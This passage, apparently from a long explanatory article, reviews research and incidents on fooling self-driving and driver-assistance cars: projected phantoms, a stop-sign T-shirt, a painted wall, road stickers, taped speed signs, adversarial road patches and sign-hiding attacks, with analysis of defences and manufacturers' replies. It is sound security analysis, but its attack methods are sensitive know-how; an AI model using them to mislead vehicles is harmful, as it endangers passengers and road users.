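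The Tesla also had sensors that measure distance, and they should have found nothing where the phantom was. In *Demo*, a short paper on the billboard test, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues wrote that when the camera and these sensors disagreed, the car treated the phantom as real. This resembles a rule of braking if either the camera or a distance sensor detects an object. The rule is defensible because car radar can receive only a weak echo from a person standing still, so a missing echo is poor evidence that the road is clear.

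The billboard result is narrower than the phrase suggests. The researchers used a television on a university road, had permission to be there, and showed the stop sign for half a second. *Demo* describes one successful run and gives no success rate. The test still shows that a car on sale at the time could stop for a sign that the driver might not notice, and the driver would then not know why the car had braked.

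### Four networks that judge one object

The 2020 paper also proposed a defence called GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. Once the ordinary detector has found an object, four small neural networks each examine a different property of it:

- *Context* is whether the object belongs where it appears. A speed limit sign among leaves does not.
- *Surface* is whether its texture suits a real object of that kind, or shows the material behind a projection.
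- *Light* is whether its brightness is plausible for the scene.
- *Depth* is whether it has the shape and distance of a real object.

A further step combines the four results into one verdict. Because the networks are separate, one convincing feature, such as a perfect outline, is less likely to determine the verdict by itself.

Nassi and colleagues report that the defence had a true positive rate of 0.994 and a false positive rate of zero. If "positive" means a phantom, as seems natural, it caught 99.4% of phantoms and never rejected a real object. They also tested it against images designed to mislead the networks.

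The zero error rate on real objects is the more important number, because a car that rejects a real stop sign may drive through a junction. It is also harder to establish. When a test finds no errors among *n* real objects, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence. With 1,000 real signs, the limit would be 0.3%, so a car that passed 200 signs a day could still reject a real one about every other day.

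Kaspersky notes another drawback: the car has to run several networks at once, which was a bigger obstacle in 2021 than it is now. Other researchers have continued the work, and the publisher's page for *Phantom of the ADAS* lists two 2024 papers on phantom detection, *PhaDe* and *DeGhost*, that cite it. There is no public evidence that Tesla, Mobileye or any other manufacturer put GhostBusters into a product, though a company might have built something similar without announcing it.

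### The stop-sign T-shirt

Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona, wore a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it and filmed how Waymo's cars responded. CarScoops reported that in his first video, a Waymo stopped when he came out from behind parked cars. Viewers objected that the car might have stopped because he was a pedestrian about to step into the road. He repeated the test from the pavement, and Mulach, a journalist at CarExpert, reported that the cars stopped in three of four attempts. At night the results were less consistent, perhaps because a shirt reflects much less light than a real sign.

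Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and neither account includes the obvious comparison of Carr standing in the same spot in a plain shirt. Mulach does report that the car drove on when Carr walked away or hid the sign. The response to hiding the sign is decent evidence that the car was reacting to the sign and not only to Carr.

Carr thought the cars might be taking him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. Waymo did not immediately comment, but the explanation is plausible, and it shows why a context check would be hard to write. The check could reject every sign on a tree, but not every sign at chest height on a person by the road, because that is sometimes a lawful order. Lidar would not have helped much, since it would have confirmed that a solid person was standing there.

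The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated entry, *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, classes the case as a hazard because nobody was hurt. An unnecessary stop does little harm on a quiet street but could do more in fast traffic.

Two years later Waymo faced the opposite error. In November 2026 it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The two cases show that Waymo's cars can err in both directions, but not that Waymo exchanged one fault for the other, since the software had presumably changed a good deal since Carr's videos. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asked what would happen if the person waving a car through a red light were not a police officer. Hand signals carry no proof of authority,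 so a car that obeys officers more readily will probably obey impostors more readily too.

### Robotaxis that people held in place

In January 2026 a man in San Francisco crossed in front of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers, then turned back and screamed at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill them. Waymo's cars are designed not to move when somebody is that close, and riders cannot take over the controls. The passengers called Waymo's support line, but staff said they would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man, he moved off, and the car drove away.

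This account comes from The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. Times reporters saw a police report that supported the account. Waymo called the episode unfortunate and a "rare occurrence".

A more violent attack followed on 9 May. Two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson, and one of them grabbed its bumper. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) records that remote support declined Watson's request to move the car while the men smashed its windows and climbed on it. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he was trapped for about ten minutes. Most of the details come from Watson's account. The car's cameras would have recorded the attack, but Waymo refused to give him the footage.

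In these two cases, the sensors correctly detected a person beside the car and the software did what its designers intended, so nothing was spoofed. The attackers only needed to know, or discover, that the car would not drive off. Better cameras, extra lidars or a phantom detector would therefore have made no difference. The Star also mentions a man who tried to cover a car's sensors in 2024 while passengers were inside. That did interfere with perception, but only after the car had stopped.

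The response is hard to change because the same rule protects people who are near a car for innocent reasons, such as someone who has fallen or a child retrieving a ball. A taxi driver can see that an attacker is clear of the wheels and pull away. A remote worker could in principle do the same, but would be relying on a video feed and might injure somebody. Fulop wanted Waymo to change its policy of not intervening when a hostile person threatens riders.

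Other passengers have preferred the car's caution. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, an author, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five men on electric bikes surrounded it and banged on the windows for about five minutes. He told the Times that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. The car's doors held and the men left, which may partly explain why his view differs from Fulop's.

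### The painted wall

A picture can also hide a real object. In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes popular science videos, drove a Tesla on Autopilot, its basic driver-assistance system, towards a polystyrene wall painted to look like the road ahead. The car went through the wall without braking, while a Lexus test vehicle from the lidar manufacturer Luminar stopped. Rober said the result showed "definitively" that Tesla's camera system would smash through a fake wall.

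Critics disputed Rober's method almost immediately. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) listed problems that The Verge had identified: Autopilot seemed to be off in parts of the test, Rober had used several takes, and Luminar had promoted the video. Another YouTuber, Kevin Paffrath, alleged that Luminar had paid Rober and that Rober had switched Autopilot off just before the impact. Rober then published raw footage. *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* (Tangermann) reported that the footage showed Autopilot disengaging 17 frames before the car hit the wall, although Rober said his feet had not touched the pedals.

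The disengagement has had more attention than it deserves, because the car was probably already too close to the wall to stop, whatever switched Autopilot off. At 30 frames a second, a common rate for video, 17 frames last just under 0.6 seconds. A car at 60 km/h covers less than ten metres in that time and needs about 20 to stop. The use of several takes is a better objection, because viewers cannot tell how the other runs ended. Luminar's interest in the result is also a reason to want an independent test.

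*Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes a similar test about a week later. Kyle Paul tested Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system, which still requires an attentive driver, against a similar wall on a closed course. A Model Y with the older HW 3 computer never detected the wall, and Paul had to brake each time. A Cybertruck with HW 4 and newer software displayed the obstacle early and stopped every time.

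The first result largely supports Rober's conclusion for older Teslas. The second shows that a car relying on cameras alone can detect a painted wall, so his general conclusion about Tesla's cameras was too broad. The reason the Cybertruck did better is less clear. Its cameras, computer and software were all newer, and MotorBiscuit noted that its runs took place in the evening, when the light no longer matched the daylight colours on the wall. That mismatch may have made the wall easier to detect. Testing both cars side by side at midday would have removed this doubt.

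### False braking and missed obstacles

A Tesla that stops for a projected pedestrian and one that drives into a wall painted to look like a road have made opposite mistakes. With a given detector, engineers can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. If the software requires a higher confidence score before it brakes, it ignores more shadows but also more real obstacles.

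Drivers call unexplained stops "phantom braking", although most have nothing to do with the projected or displayed images that researchers call phantoms. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022, when it had 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 Teslas, according to its *ODI Resume* (2022). It closed the case on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) recorded 1,182 complaints to the agency about 695,000 cars, or roughly one for every 590, and no crashes or injuries. Reports had fallen sharply after software updates, according to OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026).

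Fewer false stops could mean that the software is better at telling shadows from obstacles, or only that it brakes less readily. Complaints about braking are not enough to tell which is true. They also don't show that the cars now resist deliberate phantoms, since a projected human figure looks much more like a pedestrian than a shadow does.

Missed obstacles can be far more serious. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated a possible reason for 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a car with flashing emergency lights through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and ran four openly available detectors on the video. The detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors. The effect was strongest in the dark, and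 software that tracks objects between frames did not remove it.

The team had no access to Tesla's detector, so the study does not explain the crashes. It does show a risk of setting a high threshold, because software that ignored every detection scored below 0.5 to avoid false stops would at times have ignored a car directly in front of the camera.

### Tests on newer cars

No published study appears to have repeated the 2020 phantom tests on a current production car. The nearest work tests something else:

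- *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) put a Tesla running FSD through ten situations on a test track, and the car passed all of them. The obstacles were a solid dummy car and a dummy child, so the result shows that FSD could respond to real objects but not whether it would ignore false ones.
- *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes projected lane markings and obstacles, but on research platforms.
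- *PHANTOM* (2025) concerns flat images drawn to look solid from an approaching car, and its driving tests took place in a simulator.

The 2020 results are good evidence about two products of that time but weak evidence about cars sold today. Tesla has since replaced the hardware and rewritten much of the software. It has also stopped using radar, so its newer cars have no separate distance sensor to check the cameras against. Radar made little difference in the 2020 tests, because the car acted on the camera data when the two conflicted.

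The Cybertruck's success with the wall suggests that newer software makes better use of depth or other visual cues, which might also help it detect that a pedestrian projected onto the road is flat. This would help less with a road sign shown on a billboard, because real signs are also flat and the image is at a plausible height. The display times are the least likely of the 2020 figures to still hold, because they depended on how long each system waited before reacting, which a software update can change.

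## Altered road markings and traffic signs

The images that deceived Tesla and Mobileye cameras in 2020 looked like pedestrians and signs. Other attacks use marks that a driver would ignore or read correctly, such as small stickers on the road or a slightly altered speed limit sign. Neural networks and people rely on different features of an image, so an attacker can sometimes find a mark that changes a network's output without misleading a driver. Researchers usually search for these marks with software that adjusts a pattern until the network makes the mistake they want.

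Several teams have misled cars on sale to the public by altering road markings or traffic signs. But most of the published sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars had no effect, probably in part because a car processes a sign further after detecting it, unlike a detector tested alone.

### Two ways of steering a Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two ways of making a Model S steer wrongly. One deceived the camera, and the other required control of the car's computer.

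Researchers put small stickers on the road at a junction. Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, treated them as a lane line and followed it into the oncoming lane. The researchers did not need to break into the car.

In the second attack, the researchers steered the car with a gamepad. They had already gained full control of the Autopilot computer through software flaws that they could reach over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. The camera played no part, so this was a break-in and not spoofing. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla fixed the flaws and called the sticker attack unrealistic.

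Some press coverage confused the sticker attack with a firmware flaw that let outsiders control the steering remotely. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* began by attributing the swerve into the wrong lane to that flaw. Preparing the sticker attack did require inside knowledge of the software, which the researchers gained by studying their own car, but the attack needed no access to the target car.

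The team also tried to hide a real lane line. They succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice, and concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust against this attack. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines. The same training may explain why the false line worked, because a network that can recognise a lane from fragments may also detect one from fragments that somebody has added.

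*Too Good to Be Safe*, a 2021 follow-up by Jing, Tang and colleagues on the same car model and software, also blamed excessive sensitivity. At just over 40 km/h, their car followed a false line into the oncoming lane, ending up 5.1 metres to the side. They describe one such drive and give no success rate for the swerve.

They also argued that a driver would have no time to react, because the car would move those 5.1 metres in 0.918 seconds and people take at least 1.2 seconds to respond to something unexpected. The first number is not believable for a car that starts out driving straight:

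sideways acceleration = 2 × distance ÷ time² = 2 × 5.1 ÷ 0.918² ≈ 12 metres per second squared

That is more than the acceleration of gravity and more than the grip of ordinary tyres allows. The driver would have had more time than the paper suggests, though perhaps not enough if another car was coming.

### The 85 mph sign

By 2020 researchers had known for some years that stickers could make an experimental vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A team at the security company McAfee tested whether stickers would also fool a commercial system. They designed stickers to fool their own sign classifier, then tried them on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which used an older Mobileye camera.

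The stickers worked almost immediately. The team then removed them one by one and found that a single small piece of tape still made the car display 85 mph for a 35 mph sign. The laboratory classifier had needed several stickers, so in this case the car's system was easier to fool.

Drivers of these Teslas could set cruise control to the detected limit by double-tapping a lever. When the driver did so in the test, the car began to accelerate, and the testers braked well before it reached 85 mph. McAfee's summary that the car would "autonomously speed up to 85 mph" therefore slightly overstates what the test showed. The driver also had to engage the feature while the wrong limit was displayed.

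A simple plausibility check might have prevented this, since 85 mph is the highest speed limit in the United States and far too high for a 35 mph road. McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera. The altered sign did not fool it, but the team called this testing very limited. By then, Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read signs at all.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the problem was a broader weakness of the systems behind self-driving cars, not one specific to Tesla or Mobileye. She was right about the underlying technology, but the newer camera's success suggests that a particular attack may still fail on some products.

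### A road patch tested mostly in software

In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020, presented in 2021), Sato, Shen and colleagues studied a patch on the road printed with a pattern that makes lane-centring software misjudge where the lane goes. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system that owners can install in ordinary cars.

Because the car limits how fast the steering can turn, one misread image at 72 km/h moves it sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to mislead the software in image after image, and each new image depends on where the earlier errors have steered the car. To account for this, the researchers modelled the car's movement and searched for a pattern that would keep working as the view shifted.

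They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time to a road hazard. The tests differed in how much of the situation was real:

| Test | Real | Simulated or injected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | OpenPilot's software and the original video | The patch and the car's altered path | Over 97.5% success, in under 0.903 seconds on average |
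| Driving simulator | OpenPilot's software | The car, the road and the patch | Hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time |
| Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h | The car, the road and cardboard obstacles | The false lane readings | Hit the obstacles in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the attack |

In the Camry test, the researchers fed the false lane readings directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The test therefore shows how the car responds once it has been deceived, but not how often a patch would deceive it. The researchers had checked a miniature printed patch with a camera under 12 lighting conditions, but they never drove a car over a full-sized one.

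In the test, the car's automatic emergency braking never engaged. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten crashes, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane departure warning never sounded because it used the same false lane readings as the steering.

Sato and colleagues also tried five simple defences that filter the camera image, for example by blurring it or adding noise. When the filters were set so that they didn't affect normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The researchers thought checking against a detailed lane map was more promising, but driver assistance systems at the time generally had no such map.

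Their attack assumed full knowledge of the software, which is realistic for OpenPilot because its code is public. They could not test whether the same patches would work on Tesla's or General Motors' systems.

This kind of software can also misread a road that no attacker has altered. In simulated scenes from *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), tyre marks led OpenPilot into a wall, and damaged road surfaces often made it drift far enough sideways to leave a lane on a local road.

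### Four cars and 30 combinations

Earlier tests of sign attacks on commercial cars each used a single vehicle model. Wang and colleagues, who presented their results in February 2025, tested four borrowed or rented models, all from the 2023 or 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which one they had not tested.

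The team chose three hiding attacks, published in 2018, 2019 and 2022, that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. They built each attack on two openly available detectors, which gave six versions. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one car did both), which gave five functions to attack and 30 combinations of version and function.

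They tested each combination three times on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Car | Sign | Attack versions that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
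| Car 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |

The two successful attacks account for the overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. Both defeated Car 2's stop-sign recognition in all three runs, while the other four attacks on it failed.

The success rates in the original papers were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. The 2022 attack had a reported success rate of 89.8%, including a success against an unnamed commercial vehicle, but it failed on every car. One version of the 2018 attack, with a reported rate of only 18.9%, was one of the two that worked.

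Poor reproduction of the attacks is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because none of the original teams had released their code. On the original research models, though, two of the rebuilt attacks performed within three percentage points of the published figures, and the third performed better than published.

Three runs per combination are very few. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of 20, so any single zero in the table is weak evidence. The 84 failures across 28 combinations are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely transfer. The researchers explained that many more runs would have taken all day, and that the changing light would have made the results hard to compare.

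They also estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because the figure includes all five candidate brands, although the team tested only four, and assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells.

### Signs that a car remembers

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the researchers parked each car and showed it a genuine sign for one to three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited for up to a minute and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there. The stop sign stayed on the display until the car passed the empty spot, and the speed limit appeared as the car passed it.

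Wang and colleagues call this *spatial memorisation*: keeping a detected sign in memory until the vehicle has passed it. Ordinary object tracking typically discards an object within three seconds of last detecting it. Keeping signs in memory for longer is sensible because a lorry can block the view of a sign just before the car reaches it.

When a car stores the signs it detects, an attack that hides a sign must work at every moment when the car could detect it, while a false sign has to be detected only once.

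Suppose a car has 20 separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches. If an attack hides the sign with probability 0.9 each time, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Now suppose that the car accepts a false sign with probability only 0.1 each time. The probability that it registers the sign at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

So an attack that looks excellent on single images usually fails, while one that looks feeble usually succeeds.

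Both calculations treat the 20 chances as independent, which is a simplification. Successive camera images are nearly identical, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. If all 20 outcomes were always the same, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10%. For a real car, the success rates would normally fall between these figures and the ones calculated for independent chances.

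The study's own measures use the same idea but allow the attack's success to vary with distance. The researchers divide the approach into *n* equal stretches of road and measure the share of images in which the attack works in each, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. The number of chances to store the sign, *m*, is

*m* = detection distance ÷ (speed × time needed to store a sign)

The two success rates are then

hiding = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*)

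appearing = 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)]^(*m*/*n*)

If an attack works on half the images at every distance and has five chances, hiding an object succeeds 3% of the time and making one appear succeeds 97% of the time. These figures assume the five results are independent, so they probably exaggerate the gap.

Wang and colleagues printed the attacks, filmed them outdoors, and applied both ways of counting to research detectors. They averaged the new measures over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times up to one second. In the table, "known model" means the attack targeted the same detector its designers used to build it, and "transfer" is an average over six other detectors.

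| Attack | Average success per image | Success with memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 hiding attack, known model | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 hiding attack, known model | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 hiding attack, known model | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Three hiding attacks, transfer | 39.1% | 12.6% |
| 2019 appearing attack, known model | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| 2019 appearing attack, transfer | 31.7% | 64.2% |

An average success rate for the 2022 attack is misleading because the results varied so much with distance. The attack hid the stop sign in 88.9% of images within five metres, but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. A car that memorises the signs it detects would almost certainly have stored the stop sign at the longer distance, so hiding it at close range would have been too late.

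The 12.6% transfer rate is fairly close to the 6.67% on real cars, which the researchers take as a sign that memorisation may be a major factor. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the speeds were so different. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the slower car has about six times as many chances to detect the sign. The attack was therefore probably harder in the car-park tests than it would be on an ordinary road.

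Memorisation also can't be the whole explanation. Car 1, the only car without it, resisted all six attacks. Car 2 was the only car that failed, even though it had memorisation. Four cars are too few to establish a pattern, but the detectors in most of them were probably also harder to fool than the research models.

### Claims based on a model alone

A success rate measured on single images probably overstates how often a hiding attack will make a car miss a sign, and probably understates how often an appearing attack will make it display a false one. It can even make the weaker attack look stronger. On the detector used to build them, the 2019 paper's hiding attack was three times as successful per image as its appearing attack, but with memorisation the appearing attack was nearly twice as successful as the hiding attack.

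The same problem affects claims about progress. One refinement to an appearing attack raised its average success per image from 67.6% to 82.8%. With memorisation, the rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already worked almost every time. Reporting only the first pair of figures would make the refinement look much more important than it is.

A mediocre defence against attacks that hide a sign might be enough, because it only has to reveal the sign in one image during the approach. A defence against false signs has to work in every image, so one that catches 90% of them in single images could still let most of them through.

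When an attack makes a car misread one sign as another, as in McAfee's test, the outcome depends on whether later readings replace earlier ones. If they do, the reading closest to the sign matters most. Otherwise, the first reading matters most, and a brief mistake from far away could determine the speed limit the car displays.

Lane detection also has a gap between how the model performs and how the vehicle behaves, but for a different reason. The car continually corrects its steering instead of storing one decision and acting on it later, so a brief error has little effect while a persistent one accumulates. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) compared four types of lane detector and found that standard accuracy scores did not reflect how well each withstood attack when steering a vehicle.

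*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes tests that injected false outputs directly into the software, as in the Camry test. This is a reasonable way to study a car's safety features, but the resulting crash rate applies only when the deception succeeds. Estimating the risk from a real patch requires multiplying that rate by the probability that the patch works on the road, which is usually the less certain of the two.

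Model tests are still useful because they are cheap and repeatable, and they can show at which distances a detector is weak. But a claim that an attack endangers cars needs a test of the complete system, or at least a calculation that includes what the system does with each detection.

### False signs on newer cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so their prediction that false signs would be easier rested on calculations alone. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later provided some support for it. The researchers used an image generator to produce pictures that sign-recognition software identifies as traffic signs but most people do not, and tested the pictures on vehicles from two unnamed leading brands.

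The researchers drove each car past the picture ten times per scenario, on a sunny afternoon, and cleared the car's memory between runs. The cars displayed a false speed limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. This was higher than the 83.3% success rate per image that the same team had found in tests on research detectors, a difference consistent with memorisation.

The 97% and 6.67% results came from different attacks, different cars and probably different countries, and the newer method also transferred between research models much better than older ones. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how much easier it is to make a car detect a false sign than to hide a real one. A proper comparison would test hiding and appearing attacks of the same design on the same cars, which neither study did.

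The 97% is also based on what a researcher in the back seat saw on the display. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator. Their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of earlier attacks never did. They explain that the software recognised the older signs only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision. A false sign that the software recognises once may therefore appear on the display without changing how the car drives.

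In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the new pictures showed a real sign, and 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. Most drivers would probably not mistake the picture for a sign, but many might find it odd. An attentive driver using driver assistance would therefore have some chance of understanding why the car has displayed a speed limit that isn't posted anywhere.

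## How manufacturers and operators responded

Manufacturers have generally fixed flaws that let outsiders break into a vehicle's computer. When researchers deceived the sensors, most companies either replied that nothing needed fixing or gave no public answer. Some of these replies are reasonable for a car with an attentive driver. But the main replies date from 2019 and 2020, when few cars on public roads operated without such a driver.

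### Tesla's replies to Keen Lab

In its 2019 research on a Tesla Model S, Tencent Keen Security Lab broke into the car's computer and misled its camera. Tesla responded to each finding separately, and the lab published the responses alongside its results.

The break-in let the researchers steer the car with a gamepad. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability in a 2017 security update and released another update in 2018, both before the team reported this research. The team wrote that Tesla had fixed an earlier remote attack on Autopilot immediately after hearing about it. Both sides agree that Tesla closed a way into the Autopilot computer, but their statements may concern different reports, so it is unclear how much of the fix resulted from the team's work.

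Tesla called the stickers that led the car into the oncoming lane "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be ready to. It announced no change to the software.

The team had also switched on the car's automatic wipers by showing an image on a television directly in front of the windscreen. Tesla answered that drivers would not face this situation on the road and could set the wipers by hand. This answer is convincing because an unwanted wipe does little harm and a television in front of the car is easy to notice.

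Tesla treated the findings similarly under its bug bounty programme, which paid security researchers up to $15,000 for a flaw. Tesla had named the team in its "hall of fame" in 2016 and 2017, but the 2019 report did not qualify for a reward, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, although a spokesperson praised the work behind it.

Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems at IE Business School, told FreightWaves that Tesla was right. He compared the stickers to a booby trap and thought it would be extremely difficult to set a proper limit for this kind of interference. SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot Hack Raises New Self-Driving Car Concerns* reported that the researchers had suggested one, which was that a car should ignore a lane line if it can tell that the line leads into oncoming traffic. This rule would have prevented the swerve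 they demonstrated, but it would not stop every false line, and it could make a car ignore a legitimate one where roadworks send traffic across the centre of the road.

Tesla's current rules for researchers still centre on hacking into its systems. On its *Product Security* page, the company promises not to take legal action against people who follow its guidelines, and to make every effort to correct legitimate flaws quickly. It limits research to the "security mechanisms" of certain vehicle software, Tesla's own electronic control units and its energy products. A false lane line doesn't bypass a security mechanism, so a researcher testing one on a private road can't be sure that the promise applies.

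### Whether the driver can take over

In its reply about the stickers, Tesla said that drivers can override Autopilot by steering or braking and should always be ready to do so. The override does work, but whether it prevents a crash depends on how quickly the error develops and whether the driver is actually ready.

An attentive driver can easily correct a wrong speed. Even at a brisk 3 metres per second squared, a car that misread a 35 mph sign as 85 mph would need more than seven seconds to reach the higher speed. A swerve leaves much less time:

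sideways distance = ½ × sideways acceleration × time²

A car accelerating sideways at 2 metres per second squared, as in a firm but ordinary steering movement, moves 1.4 metres in 1.2 seconds and 6.3 metres in 2.5 seconds. The studies of false lane lines and road patches used these two times for a driver's reaction. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, one side of the car would already be over the line when the driver reacted at 1.2 seconds, and by 2.5 seconds the car would have crossed the oncoming lane. People with their hands on the wheel may feel the movement sooner, so Tesla's argument has some merit, but "easily" is too strong.

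Having the driver take over helps least when the car brakes for something that isn't there. A car braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, loses about 26 km/h in 1.2 seconds. The driver can then accelerate again, but the car behind has already had to react.

The driver may also have no reason to expect trouble, because a few small stickers at a junction don't look dangerous to a person. SlashGear pointed out that the car's systems can perceive something significantly different from what the driver sees.

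The argument is even weaker when the driver is inattentive, a concern Mobileye raised before researchers tricked its cameras. Fortune (2016) reported on a filing in which Mobileye, by then Tesla's former supplier, said it had raised safety concerns in 2015 about plans to let Autopilot users take their hands off the wheel. It said hands-free use required "proper and substantial technological restrictions". Mobileye was in a public dispute with Tesla and had reason to distance itself from Autopilot, but the NTSB's finding that drivers can disengage from driving for extended periods supports the concern.

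A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, and Waymo said in a statement quoted by The Autopian that its remote staff's role is "never to drive the vehicle remotely". They supply context that the car's software has requested, often by answering multiple-choice questions, and the software can reject their suggestions. This helps when the software is uncertain, but a successful spoof may cause a high-confidence error, which would not trigger a request for help.

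Waymo's remote staff cannot take over steering, which limits the control an intruder would gain by breaking into the remote-assistance system but also leaves staff unable to drive the car when it needs help. Senator Ed Markey still objected, according to Futurism, that the information reaching remote staff could be out of date and that the arrangement could introduce "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities".

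Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research on the altered speed sign, told Fortune in 2020 that attackers were unlikely to try such tricks "until we have truly autonomous vehicles", and he hoped manufacturers would have fixed the flaws by then. Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* that by August 2026 Waymo was operating in 11 major US cities and Tesla's Cybercab in at least seven. Tesla's 2019 answer does not apply to a car whose passengers are not expected to watch the road.

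### Phantoms and the altered speed sign

The researchers who projected phantom images at a Tesla and a Mobileye device were in contact with both companies from early May to October 2019, through bug bounty programmes. The companies' replies are public only because the researchers reported them. Neither company had replied to Threatpost by the time it published *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*.

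According to the researchers, Mobileye said there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest". Mobileye argued that the device had seen an image of a street sign, so it should accept it and move on. The researchers did not call phantoms security vulnerabilities either, but they saw a fundamental flaw in detectors that were not trained to tell real objects from fake ones.

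Mobileye's position is much easier to defend for this product than for software that controls the brakes. The device only warned the driver, so a false speed limit on its display was a small problem.

Tesla told the researchers that it could not comment because they had changed the car's internal configuration. They had switched on an experimental feature for recognising stop signs, and for this reason they left the stop-sign demonstration out of their paper. But they said the change did not affect two other results, in which the car braked for a projected person and followed projected lane lines towards oncoming traffic. Tesla's reply, as the researchers reported it, did not address either result.

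The researchers also said that Tesla's software no longer contained the experimental code. This is the only change linked to their tests, and it doesn't show that later cars resisted phantoms.

After McAfee used tape to make Mobileye's camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph, Mobileye told Fortune that such an alteration could also fool human drivers, and that it had designed the system to assist a human driver. A person might well misread a carefully altered digit, but most drivers would still know that 85 mph was far too fast for that road.

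Mobileye's newer camera resisted the altered sign in McAfee's limited test, though the reason is uncertain. ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* reported that the trick also failed on newer Teslas, but this is weak evidence of a fix, since those cars did not appear to read speed signs.

The older cars remained on the road with a camera from a supplier Tesla no longer used. The partnership ended in 2016 according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, or in 2017 according to ITPro, so it was not obvious which company would correct the fault. Newer speed-limit systems may also check signs against map data, which Fortune said manufacturers were adding. That would be a good defence against a false 85 mph reading, but it was a general improvement, not a response to this test.

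### Lidar makers and their customers

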